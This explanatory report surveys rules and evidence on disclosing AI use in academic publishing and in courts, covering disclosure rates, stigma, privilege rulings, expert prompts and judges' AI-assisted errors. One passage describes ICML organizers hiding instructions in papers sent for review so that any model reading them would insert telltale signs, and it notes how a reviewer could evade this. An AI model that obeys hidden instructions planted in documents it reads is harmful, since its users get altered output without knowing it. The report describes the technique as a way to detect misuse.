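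When a model sorts 3,000 incident reports for a study, it serves as the measuring instrument. Elsevier requires a reproducible description that includes the model's name, version and developer. To repeat the sorting, a reader would also need the prompt, the reports and settings such as how much randomness the model used. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of head and neck surgery, goes further than the big publishers' minimum. Under it, authors should provide the full prompt, the date and time of the query, and the tool and its version, and they must describe analytical uses in the abstract as well as the Methods section.

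Even with all of that, a second run may sort some reports differently, and the developer may have retired the model. The team should therefore find it most useful to publish the category the model gave each report. A sceptical reader could then draw 200 reports at random, sort them by hand and estimate the error rate without access to the model. Elsevier advises authors to keep logs, prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and to provide documentation if an editor asks. But that advice concerns manuscript preparation, where losing a log usually does less harm than in the analysis.

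When the model only gave advice, such as which statistical test to run, the reader needs to know what else the team tried, because Glickman's point about selection applies to tests as well as models.

Readers also need to know how the authors checked the AI's output. Weaver and colleagues offer sample statements for discussion, from "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content" to a description of who re-ran which analyses against the raw data. In one of the detailed samples, an author checks every study in the reference list against the original publication. This would catch invented or misrepresented studies, but finding missing ones would require repeating part of the search. Some participants in the consultation consider even this much reporting excessive.

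### Sanctions

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that nondisclosure may require corrective action and may count as misconduct "in some circumstances", but it leaves editors to decide which ones. COPE went further when it revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE now recommends retracting papers for "any form of misrepresentation", including "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)".

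*Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, in Science Editor, summarizes the criteria: retraction requires clear evidence, and undisclosed AI use is listed as one way of misrepresenting findings. The wording on undisclosed AI use therefore more plausibly covers only use that misrepresents findings, although read alone it has no materiality threshold and a grammar check could lead to retraction. Polishing a sentence does not misrepresent a finding, but concealing that a model sorted the incident reports might.

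Clear evidence will be hard to get when AI shaped only the idea or the reading. When an editor cannot resolve a credible concern, COPE provides a milder step, the expression of concern, which alerts readers to a possible problem. The absence of a disclosure proves little. As Weaver and colleagues note, authors who disclose nothing may have used no AI, thought their use too minor, hidden it or never considered the matter. Disclosure is also very rare. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) describes an analysis that found 76 cases among 75,000 papers. One proposal is to make every author sign a statement, even if it is a "null" statement that they used no AI above the threshold. This would remove some of the excuses, and a false statement would be easier to punish than an omission.

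The *Stanford Law Review* may withdraw its acceptance of an article that contains hallucinated sources, but its policy specifies no penalty for failing to disclose AI use.

The machine learning conference ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, roughly 2 percent of submissions, in each case because an author had broken its AI rules when reviewing other people's work. According to Library Learning Space (2026), the organizers hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review, so that a model given one of these papers would put telltale signs into the review it wrote. This caught reviewers who pasted in the model's text, but it would miss a reviewer who had a model judge the paper and then wrote up its verdict in her own words.

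## Do researchers comply, and what does disclosure cost them?

Most researchers who use AI to write papers do not seem to disclose it, and almost nobody has measured how many disclose using it for analysis. Disclosure rates range from 0.1 percent of published papers in one study to 64 percent of submissions to one conference. Much of that spread probably comes from how editors asked authors about AI use and what each study counted as a disclosure.

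### Seventy-six disclosures

The count of 76 disclosures among 75,000 papers, mentioned earlier, comes from He and Bu (2025), *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which PNAS published in February 2026. He and Bu examined the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals and the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, about 70 percent of the journals had a policy: 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

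Nobody can count AI-written papers directly, so He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in large groups of abstracts from the words that language models overuse. For example, if "pivotal" appeared in 1 percent of human abstracts and 11 percent of AI-written ones, a month in which it appeared in 2 percent of abstracts would look like a mixture of 90 percent human text and 10 percent AI text. He and Bu did this with all the adjectives at once and chose the mixture that best explained their frequencies.

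The AI share climbed from 2023 onward, and its growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy (p = 0.72). But most of these policies permit AI use as long as authors disclose it, so even perfect compliance would not have slowed the growth. He and Bu concede that the policies may aim to regulate AI use rather than prevent it. They also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they could not compare papers from before and after.

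A search of the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found that about 0.1 percent declared AI help with writing. A program picked out passages that mentioned AI tools near words such as "used" or "assisted", and a language model judged whether each passage was such a declaration. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that the analysis doesn't establish that journal policies caused the rise. About 70 percent of journals have a policy, and two thirds of the disclosures appeared in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference.

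### The arithmetic behind "one in 40"

He and Bu divided the estimated AI share by the disclosure rate and got a ratio of about 40 to 1 for the first quarter of 2025. The disclosure rate was 0.43 percent, so the AI share must have been about 17 percent. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that one in 40 papers suspected of using AI tools discloses it, but He and Bu did not identify any suspect papers. They estimated the AI share across a large set of abstracts and took the disclosure rate from a much smaller set of full texts.

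That set includes only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43 percent represents at most 19 papers. With so few papers, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 26 to 68.

Some biases make the ratio too low. If AI had supplied half the text of each affected abstract, a 17 percent share of AI text would mean that 34 percent of papers used AI, and the ratio would be 80 to 1. The full-text set also leans heavily towards open-access journals, where the AI share is higher than average.

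Other biases make the estimate too high as a measure of rule-breaking. About 30 percent of the journals had no AI policy. Some of the AI text comes from light editing, which many rules exempt, and the method cannot tell editing from drafting. It may also mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. A few journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, which a search of published papers would miss.

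The search may also have missed some published statements. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found disclosures in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles from the first seven months of 2025. That is 2.5 percent, about six times He and Bu's rate for the start of the same year. Other specialist counts are similar. UAB (2025) reports 1.7 percent of nearly 2,000 radiology papers, and *Lexical Diffusion* reports 4.4 percent of 633 articles in one ophthalmology journal. If the rate were 2.5 percent everywhere, "one in 40" would become about one in 7. Fields differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that "one in 40" is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

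### Asking at submission

Journals that make every author answer a question about AI get more disclosures. BMJ Group made the question compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found that 5.7 percent of submissions to 49 journals by that November disclosed AI use (1,431 of 25,114). Of those who disclosed, 87 percent had used AI to improve their writing.

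Since August 2023, the 13 JAMA Network journals have asked authors to declare AI use. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that 2.7 percent of 82,829 submissions did so. A later count of more than 105,000 submissions found an overall rate of 3.3 percent, which rose from 1.71 percent at the start to 5.97 percent by October 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article.

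In *JAMA Network Open*, 4.1 percent of submissions declared AI use on the form. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles that the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025, and found that only 15 (0.2 percent) disclosed AI help with writing. Of the 195 articles that a detector flagged, 3.1 percent carried a disclosure. Part of the twentyfold gap between the form and the acknowledgments is an artefact, because many of the articles predate ChatGPT and the search covered only help with writing. Editors had also rejected some submissions, and across the JAMA Network they were more likely to reject a submission without review if it declared AI use.

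The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which also requires disclosure at submission, ran an AI detector on its manuscripts. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that the detector flagged 23 percent of the abstracts submitted in 2024, though it could not distinguish drafting from translation or editing. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25 percent of authors disclosed their AI use. If that figure covers only authors of flagged manuscripts, which is the natural reading, disclosure could be several times more common at the AACR than among flagged articles in *JAMA Network Open*, but most of these authors broke the rule.

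A compulsory question probably works better than relying on authors to mention AI in the acknowledgments, because those who want to hide their use of it have to give a false answer rather than just leave out a sentence. The answer may also go only to the editors, which makes it easier to be honest.

A form can also help authors remember how they used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) presents one that takes authors through six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and generates a statement from their answers. In the study, 31 authors wrote disclosures for their own papers with and without the form. Statements made with it were more complete and 127 characters longer on average, and the authors felt no less comfortable with them. The researchers asked all 31 to write a disclosure, so the study measures how fully people disclose but not whether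 they would choose to.

Even compulsory disclosure forms record far less AI use than surveys do. The preprint of the BMJ study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, cites surveys in which 28 to 76 percent of researchers said they had used AI in their research, and concludes that compulsory questions may have limited value. But the surveys covered any past use, while the form covers one manuscript, so someone who used AI for one paper in ten would truthfully answer yes to the survey and no on most forms. Some use may still go unreported, because the BMJ manuscripts had almost nine authors on average and the one who fills in the form may not know what the others did.

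Disclosure rates are very different in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64 percent of 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 and in 40 percent of 3,216 papers accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a language-processing conference. These figures include statements that no AI was used. ICLR's rule covers any use of a language model, and the conference encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section. This may have much the same effect as a form, because a missing section is easy to notice.

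The high rate does not mean that readers learned much. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authorship did not explain the repetition. The statement says that the authors used a model only to polish the text, and a detector classed the statement itself as AI-generated.

### Drafting and analysis

Nearly all of these figures concern writing. Detectors read prose, so they cannot show that a model cleaned the data or chose the statistical test. Several of the disclosure counts also left analysis out by design:

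| Study | What it counted | Disclosure rate | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers | 0.1% | Writing only |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 published articles | 0.2% | Writing only |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 ICLR submissions | 64% | Mostly writing and code; omits uses described only in the methods |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions | 5.7% | All uses; 3.1% of disclosures concerned collecting or analyzing data |
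| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions | 2.7% | All uses; 11.8% of disclosures concerned data analysis and statistics |

The forms therefore give the only direct evidence here on disclosure of AI use in analysis, and the numbers are very small. At BMJ Group, 44 submissions disclosed using AI to collect or analyze data, or about one in 570. In the later JAMA count, statistical modelling and other data analysis made up 13.6 percent of disclosures, or about one in 220 submissions. None of these studies estimated how many authors actually used AI for analysis, so one in 220 could be most of the true figure or a hundredth of it.

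### Why authors do not disclose

Unclear rules partly explain why researchers don't disclose AI use. Before building their form, Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, including reviewers and editors, and 8 of them had never written an AI disclosure. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* suggests that authors may differ over which uses to disclose. ICLR's high disclosure rate fits this explanation, since its rule covers "any use" and leaves little to interpret. But the AACR's figures suggest that even a clear rule can fail.

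Many authors also believe that they need not disclose AI editing. One academic in the design sessions said of language correction that "it would never cross my mind to declare that". Later in the same session she remembered that she had also used AI to invent titles for her papers, a creative use she had counted as editing until the conversation prompted her to think about it. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which people's own sense of what was appropriate, and the feeling that AI use had become normal, emerged as possible reasons for not disclosing it.

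Authors who disclose AI use mention editing most, even though researchers consider it less necessary to disclose than some other uses. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Yet editing appeared in 96.5 percent of ICLR disclosure statements and synthetic data in 2.1 percent. Editing may be much more common. It is also the safest use to admit, and an author can mention it while leaving out a use that would raise questions.

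Glynn, a critic whom Bradford quotes in The Scientist, wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because the term has no clear boundary. That would remove one excuse for not disclosing AI use, but it would also add thousands of statements about grammar correction to the few disclosures that matter.

Fear of stigma is the most common explanation for why researchers don't disclose AI use. Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers in responsible AI use, calls it the main reason in The Scholarly Kitchen. He argues that one editor or reviewer who dislikes AI is enough for disclosure to hurt an author. His company, which sells services to authors, sees a surge of requests to remove the traces of AI from texts. He has a commercial interest, and his evidence is what researchers told him in training sessions, but the requests are hard to explain without some fear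 of discovery. He also notes that some authors know publishers seldom check. Matsubara adds that journals do not explain how they weigh a disclosure, so authors may fear that disclosing AI use will lower the score of a polished manuscript.

### What disclosure costs

Experiments give the fear some support. In the 13 that Schilke and Reimann ran for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, among others. They placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not disclose, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people see AI-assisted work as a less legitimate way of doing the job. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI only proofread the text or that a human had checked it, did not prevent the loss of trust, according to the University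 of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

Readers react differently to disclosure. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reviews research in which disclosure reduced trust less among people with positive attitudes to AI, and in which readers who knew little about AI were more likely to see its use as a sign of laziness or incompetence. The amount of detail in the disclosure also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 news readers articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that only some disclosures reduced trust.

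The evidence on scientific writing is weaker and points the other way. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues gave 69 readers with machine-learning knowledge three kinds of abstract: human-written, AI-generated, and human-written with AI editing. Half knew which kind they were reading, and the rest had to guess and did no better than chance. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the AI-edited abstracts averaged 0.83 among readers who knew and 0.28 among those who guessed. For human-written abstracts the figures were 0.78 and 0.38, and for AI-generated ones 0.54 and 0.51.

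This is an imperfect test of disclosure because the readers who guessed had to think about AI with every abstract, which made them suspicious in a way that ordinary readers may not be. Labels may have helped by settling the doubt, which would explain why human-written abstracts gained as well. All of the readers had used language models, and none was deciding whether to publish a named colleague's paper. The penalty may be small among people who use AI routinely and judge a text by its content, but whether that holds for a sceptical reviewer remains open.

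Journal records also cannot show whether disclosing AI use itself makes rejection more likely, because weak papers may contain more AI text. JAMA submissions that declared AI use were more likely to be rejected before review. But AACR editors also rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before review, and most of those authors had probably disclosed nothing.

The usual reply to the argument from stigma is that concealing AI use damages trust more than disclosing it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. But an author who cares only about trust still does better by hiding AI use whenever the trust lost through exposure, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is less than the trust lost by disclosing. If exposure lost an author twice as much trust as disclosure, hiding would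 be the better choice as long as the chance of exposure stayed below one half.

Schilke and Reimann suggest in The Conversation (2025) that the threat of exposure can motivate compliance if organizations enforce a policy strictly, for example with AI detectors. This could work for AI-written prose, but even severe punishment would do little to make researchers disclose that they used AI to form a hypothesis, search the literature or sort a dataset, because the chance of exposure is close to zero.

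Journals could instead lower *d*, the penalty for disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers, partly because they can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker. This burden is uneven because, as Evanko and Di Natale found, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi also note that an early disclosure can protect an author if a detector later overestimates their AI use. Schilke and Reimann think the penalty would shrink in workplaces that treat AI use as normal. Researchers may be starting to see it as normal, but many seem to have stopped disclosing it for that reason.

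## When must litigants, lawyers and expert witnesses reveal prompts and AI drafts?

A judge can order a party to disclose how it used AI and punish a refusal, whereas a journal editor can only ask an author. Some courts require a statement about AI use in every filing prepared with its help. In other courts, the question of disclosure comes up when one side of a lawsuit demands the other's prompts.

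### Statements in court filings

Courts began to require disclosure of AI use after lawyers filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), by a Civil Justice Council working group on civil procedure in England and Wales, collects examples from abroad. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief "prepared using generative artificial intelligence" must disclose this on its first page, and the judge may then ask which parts were prepared that way. In cases before José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing must identify the portions that contain generated content, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they verified every citation.

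Suppose a lawyer asks a model for the strongest objections to her argument and answers them in her own words. She has arguably used AI to prepare the brief, so both rules seem to cover her. Under Arteaga's order she would have to explain what she used the model for, even though the brief contains no generated text. The Federal Court of Canada's notice of May 2024, however, required a declaration when a document contained AI-generated content, but not when AI had only criticized or suggested changes to text that a person had written and could revise by hand.

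Other courts require less disclosure. In New South Wales, a lawyer who used AI to prepare written submissions must verify in them that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. Singapore's courts don't expect a statement in advance, but may ask someone to declare that they followed the guidance on AI.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, after mostly critical comments from lawyers. The English working group also opposed a rule covering written arguments and pleadings, which set out each side's case. Such a rule would have to define which uses count, which gets harder as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software. The group feared that statements about AI would prompt further questions and cause delay, and that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Lawyers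 already have a duty not to mislead the court, and judges can respond to a lawyer citing an invented case with anything from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings.

The group kept to this position in its final report in October 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the report recommended no general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or name their tools. The committee that writes England's civil procedure rules has yet to act on the recommendations.

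For written argument, this seems right. A judge can look up a citation without knowing who found it, and if AI leads a lawyer to overlook an unhelpful case, her opponent has a strong incentive to point it out. Nobody had that incentive when the ministry analyst overlooked an objection. The safeguard is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer. People who represent themselves also have no professional regulator, and the working group thought that a declaration from them might at least warn the court of possible errors, though they could ignore the requirement. In February the group left open whether to require one, and in October it called for guidance "as a matter of urgency".

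### Witness statements

The rules for evidence are stricter because witnesses are supposed to give it in their own words. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the English group wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. New South Wales already requires affidavits to state that AI did not generate their content.

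The word "influenced" would extend the English declaration to AI use that leaves no text behind. The group says it cares about the result of the use, not the use itself, so a witness could presumably have software transcribe her interview. But a witness who has read an AI-written chronology may remember events in its order. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure whether even routine preparation and research would count.

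The declaration also depends on witnesses noticing when AI has influenced them. Most people in the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues did not seem to notice, so a witness could sign in good faith and be wrong. In February the working group recognized that a statement prepared with AI could mislead the court unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews. Unlike a declaration, a recording would let the other side compare what the witness first said with what she signed.

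### Attorney-client privilege and work product

In the US, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A litigant's prompts and AI drafts may be relevant, so whether the other side sees them usually depends on two protections.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. The Supreme Court established it in 1947 in *Hickman v. Taylor* so that lawyers could develop their cases in private. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) now protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative" and gives extra protection to the thinking of lawyers and other representatives.

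Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege, but work product normally loses its protection only if the disclosure goes to an adversary or makes it much more likely that an adversary will get the material. Typing a case strategy into a chatbot could therefore end the privilege but leave the work-product protection intact.

### Four rulings from 2026

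Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports outlining his possible defense. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read documents Heppner had written using Claude. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect what users typed and disclose it to third parties, and because Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Heppner had also typed in information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that this waived any privilege in that information. The documents were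 not protected as work product because the lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them. Rakoff said Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed Heppner to use it.

Rakoff first announced the ruling from the bench on 10 February 2026. The same day, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. It reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an adversary.

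In the third case, Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing his former employer V2X for discrimination. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using because he appeared to have given it confidential company information. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, held that Rule 26(b)(3) gives a self-represented litigant some protection for AI-assisted preparation. But Morgan had to name any AI platform he had used on V2X's confidential information. He had not shown how a product's name would reveal his strategy, and V2X needed the name to find out whether its information was safe.

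In *Tate*, the Texas Business Court also protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations after the judge read them privately, though it ordered an inventory. It applied a state rule that covers material prepared for litigation "by or for a party". Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* reports that the court sided with *Warner* and *Morgan*.

| Case | Who used AI | Rule applied | What the user had to reveal |
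|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Federal case law on privilege and work product | All of the roughly 31 documents |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Federal work-product protection | None of the AI material |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Federal Rule 26(b)(3) | The name of any tool used on confidential information |
| *Tate* | Litigant in a state civil case | Texas Rule 192.5(a)(1) | An inventory, but not the conversations |

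### Does *Heppner* conflict with the others?

Dominguez Braswell thought the cases differed because *Heppner* was a criminal prosecution, whereas *Morgan* was a civil case under a rule that protects a party's own work. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, which could not happen in *Morgan* because a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. The *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) likewise lists the work-product holding in *Heppner* as one for the criminal context.

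These differences explain the outcomes, but the disagreement remains. Rakoff expressly rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil decision from the same district that had protected a plaintiff's material without requiring proof that a lawyer directed the work. In his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and extending it to work that no lawyer requested undermines that purpose. This reasoning applies equally to civil and criminal cases.

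Suppose a civil litigant has a lawyer but asks ChatGPT about her case without telling him. Under Rakoff's reasoning, the other side could read the conversation, but under Dominguez Braswell's reading of Rule 26(b)(3), it would be protected as her own work product. Neither *Warner* nor *Morgan* settled this, because both plaintiffs represented themselves, though many clients with lawyers presumably use ChatGPT this way. The Texas court described its state rule as broader than a federal standard that requires a lawyer's direction. That description fits *Heppner*, but Rule 26(b)(3) has nearly the same "by or for" wording as the Texas rule.

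The judges also disagree about privacy. Rakoff held that someone who accepts a policy like Anthropic's cannot reasonably expect confidentiality. Dominguez Braswell answered that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies, that nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all privacy, and that the design of chatbots invites people to confide in them. But Rakoff was ruling on attorney-client privilege, which requires confidentiality, and Dominguez Braswell on work product, which tolerates some disclosure, so judges with these opposing views of privacy could still agree on who wins a particular case.

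Commentators disagree about whether a chatbot is more like a person one talks to or a tool one writes with. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that builds AI for courts, criticized *Heppner* in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against them. Comparing a chatbot to a tool does little to help litigants claim privilege because, as Rakoff pointed out, using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged. The comparison does help them claim work-product protection, since notes for a lawsuit can qualify whether the author uses a pen or a chatbot. For that reason, *Warner* has the better argument on waiver.

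All four are trial-court rulings, so none binds other courts. Until an appeals court decides the question, a client with a lawyer is safest using AI at the lawyer's direction, on a service whose terms forbid the provider from sharing what she enters or training on it.

### Confidential files

A judge may issue a protective order that limits what each side can do with the other's confidential documents. These orders now often matter more to AI users than the rules on filings, because they can require disclosure before anyone has used an AI tool.

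In *Morgan*, Judge Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI system unless the provider's contract forbids it to train on the data, restricts disclosure to third parties and lets the user delete all of it. Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written documentation of it. The judge acknowledged that this rules out most free or cheap AI tools and puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

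On 2 December 2026 a magistrate judge, Jennifer Wieland, went further and held that giving an AI program access to files amounted to submitting them, according to Robinson (2026) in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. Alan Tillman, who is defending a trademark suit by Airbnb without a lawyer, had agreed to a protective order that required him to certify safeguards in writing before he submitted confidential material to an AI tool. He kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and told its lawyers that he had uploaded nothing, but he had given OpenAI's Codex, an agent that can work through files on a computer, access to the folder.

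Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion. But she refused to ban him from using AI elsewhere in the case, and she did not strike his filings, though he had testified that ChatGPT helped to draft "pretty much every document". Such certificates are also hard to give honestly. Tillman, for example, said he could erase his own folder at the end of the case but could not vouch for the provider's backups.

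Airbnb learned the details of his setup in stages, from a deposition and then from emails. The rule required disclosure in advance, but the information came out because Airbnb had lawyers who kept asking for it.

### Expert witnesses

The other side is entitled to test how an expert witness reached her opinion, so her AI use is harder to shield from disclosure than a litigant's. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey in which 20 percent of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. It also cites *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert used AI to draft his report and accidentally gave a federal court in Minnesota false information.

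In *Cornwall Council v M*, an English family court case, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot, without disclosing it, to produce a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report and could not give the report much weight, according to So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*. AI use also backfired on an expert who had used ChatGPT to help create his report for a multimillion-dollar US lawsuit, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

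The English working group wants experts to declare any AI that generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Joanna Smith, the High Court judge who co-chaired the group, told experts in November 2026 to start disclosing now. She warned of searching cross-examination for those who do not disclose uses that "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. She expects experts to concentrate on the method and why AI was appropriate for it, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. In February the group had proposed that they always name it.

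In the US, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would not apply to an expert who uses AI and then testifies to her own opinion. The version that the federal judiciary released for comment in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

Since 2010, US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(4) has protected drafts of an expert's report, whatever form they take, so that lawyers and experts can work on the text without creating material for cross-examination. An AI-written draft would probably be protected too. But Rule 26(a)(2) requires the report to state the basis for each opinion, and the prompts that shaped an opinion may be part of that basis.

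In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental case over a fuel terminal in New Haven, a federal court in Connecticut had to rule on such prompts. The foundation's expert was Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Her research assistant ran documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o to find those relevant to particular questions, and according to the foundation, the model returned lists of document numbers. Oreskes called this using "AI as a sieve". The model's output helped determine what she read, even if none of it appeared in her report.

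Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation in May 2026 to hand over any prompts that the expert or her team had used to produce the report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision to treat an expert's prompts as part of her methodology. The order was on hold until November, when District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld it in full. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions. If other courts agree, experts will have to disclose such prompts with their reports, even if the other side doesn't ask.

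The English group had found it hard to see why an expert should necessarily disclose using AI to extract material from a large set of documents. The Connecticut approach looks better where the expert relies on the AI's selection. If the AI missed a document that contradicts her, she can't discuss it, and cross-examining her about the documents she did read won't reveal the omission. With the prompts, Shell could run the same search or see that the question was one-sided.

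If the foundation's lawyers had used the same prompts to pick documents for their own preparation, they would have had a strong argument for keeping the prompts secret. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), which Dominguez Braswell cites, a federal appeals court treated a lawyer's selection of documents from thousands as protected work product. It makes sense to treat experts differently, because a lawyer argues from documents that both sides can read, while an expert asks the court to rely on her judgment of them. But the difference could tempt lawyers to run the search themselves and pass the results to the expert. A court would then have to decide whether the lawyers' prompts had become part of the basis for her opinion.

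The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply. It may have little to hand over from the early stages of the work, because it told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

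## Must a judge say that AI helped to draft a ruling?

A judge usually doesn't have to disclose that she used AI, although a lawyer in the same case may have to tell the court that she used it, and an expert may have to hand over her prompts. The public knows about AI use in federal judges' chambers largely from one survey and two rulings that contained serious errors.

### Two withdrawn rulings

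On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about its errors. According to Grassley (2025), a letter from the senator who then took up the matter, the opinion quoted statements that the defendants said they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cases.

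Neals (2025) explained in October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of both the chambers and the school. Someone then put an early draft on the docket before the usual checks. Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but only by word of mouth, so he put the ban in writing and tightened his review of opinions.

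In the second case, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, his order of 20 July 2025 listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and that this draft had also skipped review. A second clerk now checks every draft, and staff attach printouts of each cited case from the legal database Westlaw.

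Neither judge's first explanation mentioned AI. A footnote in Neals's final opinion says that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", and Wingate's court called its mistakes "clerical". Both judges acknowledged the AI use only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about it.

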